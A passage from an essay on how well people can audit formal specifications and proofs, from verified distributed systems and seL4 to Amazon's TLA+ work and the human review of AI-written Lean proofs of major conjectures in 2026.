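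Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar teams had not tried to prove liveness, and a server that never responds can still satisfy a safety property. AI-written specifications may have the same gap. Cheng and colleagues report that 99.1% of the invariants in the runs of Specula, the system that models production software, were safety properties.

The most useful bug for an auditor is the one in IronFleet's specification, which didn't require the program to detect duplicate requests. The program did detect them, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched the detection off by changing seven lines, it still passed verification. In a payment system, that change could cause a customer to be charged twice. The developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of the guarantee didn't include handling each request exactly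 once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether an auditor approved the specification would have depended on whether they shared that definition or expected the usual behaviour.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. A client uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and the test should check that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. The assertion checked the post again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

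Mutation can find omissions like IronFleet's. The researchers built a tool that disabled parts of the program at random. The tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to remove the duplicate detection without breaking the proof, and the researchers had to specify which functions to try.

The study is also good evidence for verification. The researchers counted 555 bugs, 12 of them in protocols, in a year of reports for four widely used unverified systems. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They warn against comparing totals because the unverified systems are bigger and have far more users. Their explanation for the lack of protocol bugs is that a verified component fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or a tool has a matching one. The components where they found bugs were usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of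 the trusted base, so an auditor with little time should start there.

### seL4 and the HACMS attacks

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. Testing had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

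The specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. It is still easier to read than the code because it leaves out much of the detail, but few people could keep all of it in mind. The team later proved properties of the specification that are shorter to state, such as that a program can't change another program's data without permission. An auditor can judge that property without knowing how the kernel schedules its work.

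Klein and colleagues listed the parts they had assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware. A later project removed the compiler from the list by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The hardware assumption was harder to defend. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program read the kernel's memory by timing its own access to data. seL4's developers had to add a defence for affected processors. The theorems were still correct because they had never covered timing.

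DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software with professional attackers from 2012 to 2017. A "red team" first took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its critical software with verified and automatically generated components, and the red team couldn't break in. On Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, engineers used seL4 to separate the flight software from less trustworthy programs. The red team started with full control of one compartment and tried for six weeks to get out, but failed.

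The failed attacks are some evidence that the helicopter's defenses worked, because the same team had already hacked the original quadcopter. But much of the helicopter's software remained unverified, and the proof only had to show that an intruder in one compartment couldn't reach the others, which didn't require a model of the weather or the pilot.

### Specifications at Amazon

Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that Amazon's engineers had been using TLA+ since 2011, on ten large systems. A 939-line model for Amazon's DynamoDB database exposed three bugs, one of which appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps. That bug had got through design reviews, code reviews and testing. The engineers usually needed two or three weeks to learn enough TLA+ to get useful results.

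They were checking designs, though, and Newcombe and colleagues admitted they didn't know whether the running code matched those designs. In 2021 another Amazon team, led by James Bornholt, described a way to narrow this gap for part of the S3 storage service. Engineers wrote simple reference models in the same programming language as the product, and automated tests compared the two whenever the code changed. The approach stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. It doesn't prove that the code is correct, but engineers who had never studied formal methods could read and update the models.

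Microsoft's work on its Confidential Consortium Framework shows why it matters to compare a specification with the code. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* reports that the engineers corrected safety violations that existed only in the specification, and that the code had bugs that checking the specification could not find. The engineers first spotted many bugs while writing the specification, because writing it made them read the code with particular rules in mind. AI agents seem to benefit from this work too. Of the 249 bugs Specula found, 49 came up while the agents were reading code and building models, without the model checker. People who only approve finished drafts lose the chance to find bugs this way.

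*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes how researchers ran the existing specifications for one of Amazon's verified C libraries through different tools. Amazon's engineers had written the specifications in C, reviewed them and measured which lines the verifier reached. The researchers still found several errors, including some that had survived for years after the coverage reports showed signs of a problem. Vacuity detection caught one pattern of error. Another error was in a stub, a short stand-in for a function that the verifier would otherwise have to analyse in full. The error in this stub, which stood in for deleting an item from a hash table, hid a second error in the specification.

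In a newer Amazon product, Automated Reasoning checks, an AI system drafts the specification. A company uploads a policy, and the system turns it into variables and logical rules. Someone at the company reviews and tests the rules, and a solver then compares a chatbot's answers with them. Suppose the policy grants leave to "staff who have worked here a year and are full-time or have a manager's approval". The system could write either of these rules:

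- (a year's service and full-time) or approval
- a year's service and (full-time or approval)

They differ for somebody with approval and six months' service. The solver will apply whichever rule the reviewer accepts.

Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2025 that their method exceeded 99% soundness on its benchmarks, meaning it almost never approved an invalid statement. The method translates each statement several times and compares the results to guard against mistranslation. The 99% figure does not measure how often reviewers notice a misdrafted rule.

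### An engineer who didn't read the code

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) reports an IBM case study that took the division of labour further. Farchi described bank transfers in English with some mathematics, and ChatGPT wrote the program, the proofs and a version of the specification in Z. Farchi reviewed everything except the code and judged the program by its output.

The first program was 106 lines of Python and transferred money between six accounts. When Farchi added scheduled transfers to the specification, ChatGPT wrote a new program of 265 lines. The central requirement was still that the total amount of money stay the same, and the program checked this before and after each transfer.

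Asking for a proof exposed several flaws in Farchi's text. One formula added up the names of the accounts instead of their balances, and the text didn't specify whether a balance could go negative. Farchi then found a more serious flaw in ChatGPT's Z version, which named the user making a transfer and the account to debit but didn't require the user to own the account. The proof hadn't exposed this because transferring money out of someone else's account doesn't change the total balance.

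The published lemma has another gap, which the paper doesn't mention. It gives the new balances after a transfer as

- old balance − amount, for the source account;
- old balance + amount, for the target account;
- old balance, for every other account.

The specification doesn't require the source and target to be different. If somebody transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, the first line gives 70 and the second gives 130, but the balance should still be 100. The proof treats the source and target as two accounts, so it doesn't cover this case.

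Farchi had also asked ChatGPT what a test run should include to cover the requirement. ChatGPT listed five conditions, such as successful and failed transfers and several transfers in one step. Farchi judged that these exercised every path that could break the rule, but none of them requires a transfer from an account to itself. The simulation picks both accounts at random, so such transfers may well have happened anyway. The total stayed the same in every run, and a program that subtracts 30 and then adds 30 to the result would handle a self-transfer correctly.

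As Farchi acknowledges, this is one person's case study with no comparison group, and the same person wrote the specification and judged the result. We can't infer from it how often such reviews succeed, but it shows that a reviewer can catch a missing rule that a proof does not reveal, and that a short, carefully reviewed proof can still have a gap. Conservation of money is also unusually easy to state and check, but a program that ignored every transfer would satisfy it.

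### How a Lean proof can settle the wrong question

Mathematicians now face the same review problem on a much larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, counts 290 results with code. For around 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper.

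A formal statement can also look right but be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Xena gives a plausible Lean version: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker will therefore reject any attempted proof of it, though it will accept a disproof.

The danger therefore depends on which way the mistake goes:

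| Mistake in the statement | An AI system tries to prove it | An AI system tries to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a true claim false, as with the zeros | The attempt fails, and someone may investigate | A worthless disproof passes |
| It makes a hard claim easy | A worthless proof passes | The attempt fails |

Erdős problem 124, which is about writing numbers as sums of powers, is a real example of the second mistake. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of it. Paul Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. The Lean statement also omitted the condition, so a reviewer who compared it with either of those two papers would have found nothing wrong unless they knew what Erdős intended.

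A proof can be correct but answer the wrong question even when it isn't written in Lean. Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system on several hundred Erdős problems and had experts grade 200 of its answers, written in ordinary mathematical language. The experts judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. In the other 50, the system had interpreted the wording in a way that made the problem easy.

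Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of open problems stated in Lean, is especially prone to misstatements because its statements don't come with proofs. Its maintainers ask people to report any they find. A surprisingly short AI proof or disproof is a useful warning that a statement may be wrong. Length is a problem for some statements. A proposed version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, according to Xena.

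The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable for an error that defines a group wrongly and leaves the real one off the list, because the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and have no proof. But a definition that lets in too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

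Official wording can also be weaker than people expect. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI resolved the prize problem on fluid flow by proving statements C and D of the official version, in which a smooth flow breaks down. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so the result must use an outside force to set it moving. The official wording allows such a force, but a reader who heard only that fluids can "blow up" might have pictured a flow that does so without one.

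### Who read the statements in 2026

The best-documented case involves two announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a set of three-variable constraints, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their disproofs on 26 October. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) traces who compared the formal statements with the papers.

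Anthropic reported that AI models had made the comparison, and that other instances of the same models had reviewed the Lean proof. It kept the file with the statement short so that people could check it, but knew of nobody who had. OpenAI named no one. Its Lean theorem also gives a slower algorithm than its paper does:

| | Time for n switches |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) |
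| OpenAI's Lean theorem | 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n) |

Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either result disproves the hypothesis. The difference matters only to readers who need the exact speed, and they are relying on the paper for it.

Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers refer to one closer to an ordinary computer. This is a gap in a world model, even though the subject is pure mathematics. Carlos Toledo, an outside volunteer, reported on 6 November that he had closed the gap for both proofs, but Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs, and some steps are still in ordinary prose. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements by hand but didn't compare them with the papers, so his reading can show that the statements make sense but not that they match the announcement.

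Less has been documented about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version on 6 October, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. OpenAI described its manuscripts as being at different stages of verification (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). More than a month after the release, Xena noted that people had not yet systematically compared the Lean statements with the papers for many of the results. It is unclear whether anyone has done so for Unique Games.

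Such a reader wouldn't need OpenAI's paper, because Subhash Khot published the conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, you give each of many variables one of k labels. Each constraint links two variables, and the label of one determines the label of the other. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 and δ > 0, however small, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

- games in which some labelling satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints, and
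- games in which no labelling satisfies more than a share δ.

Small changes to the statement matter a lot. If ε is 0, the problem is easy, because you can guess one label and work out the others. If 1 − ε becomes 1/2, the statement follows from work that mathematicians finished in 2018. A reviewer would check those two numbers and the word "every", then read the definition of NP-hard, which again needs a model of a computer.

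Anthropic posted a 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Anthropic stated in its repository that no human mathematician had checked the proof. OpenAI posted its version less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). These line counts cover the whole of each formalisation, and the part a person has to read should be far shorter.

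A reviewer of that part would closely check the definition of a circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications that can use an intermediate result many times. If the definition allowed each result to be used only once, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of computation, and the proof checker would still accept a proof of it. Anthropic's theorem covers every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If it mistakenly said that the permanent, the usual example of a hard polynomial, is hard over every field, the mistake would probably be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. It is false in fields where 1 + 1 = 0, because there the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

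People can also review AI-written mathematics by reading the argument itself. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Readers who follow an argument in ordinary mathematics will often notice if it answers a different question from the one posed. But mathematicians can't do this for hundreds of papers a month, so they have to rely heavily on the formal statements.

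### Why a theorem is easier to audit than a cold store

The Riemann hypothesis shows how little of a formal proof people can need to read. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean. The statement was already in Mathlib, where people had reviewed it before the proof existed. It is that, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but a Lean function has to return something for every input.

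Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, doesn't understand the proof but told NPR he was more confident in it than in any other he had encountered. That confidence depends partly on zeta being defined correctly. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals the familiar sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever the real part of s is above 1. If the definition were wrong, that proof would probably have failed. Every known theorem proved about a definition tests it in this way, so a popular definition gets many tests from people with no stake in the latest proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation is meant for problems that use mostly existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup, and reviewers check each new problem.

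The cold-store model is hard to audit even though it is only four lines long. Mathematicians can compare a formal theorem with a published one, and prove facts about its definitions that they already know to be true. The limit of 0.05 °C on the disturbance has no such reference, so someone has to measure it in that particular store. Unlike a theorem, the limit may also become wrong later, for example by summer or after a latch breaks.

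The difference is smaller for parts of the physical world that many people share. Fonseca and colleagues found a custom-built shim layer in all three systems they studied, and recommended reusable ones that teams could document and test properly. Makers of vaccine refrigerators could similarly publish a model of each compressor with its measured limits. Hundreds of clinics could then test the same model against their temperature logs, and a correction from one would help the rest. Each clinic would still have to describe its own door, and a shared model can still be wrong, as the RISC-V bug shows.
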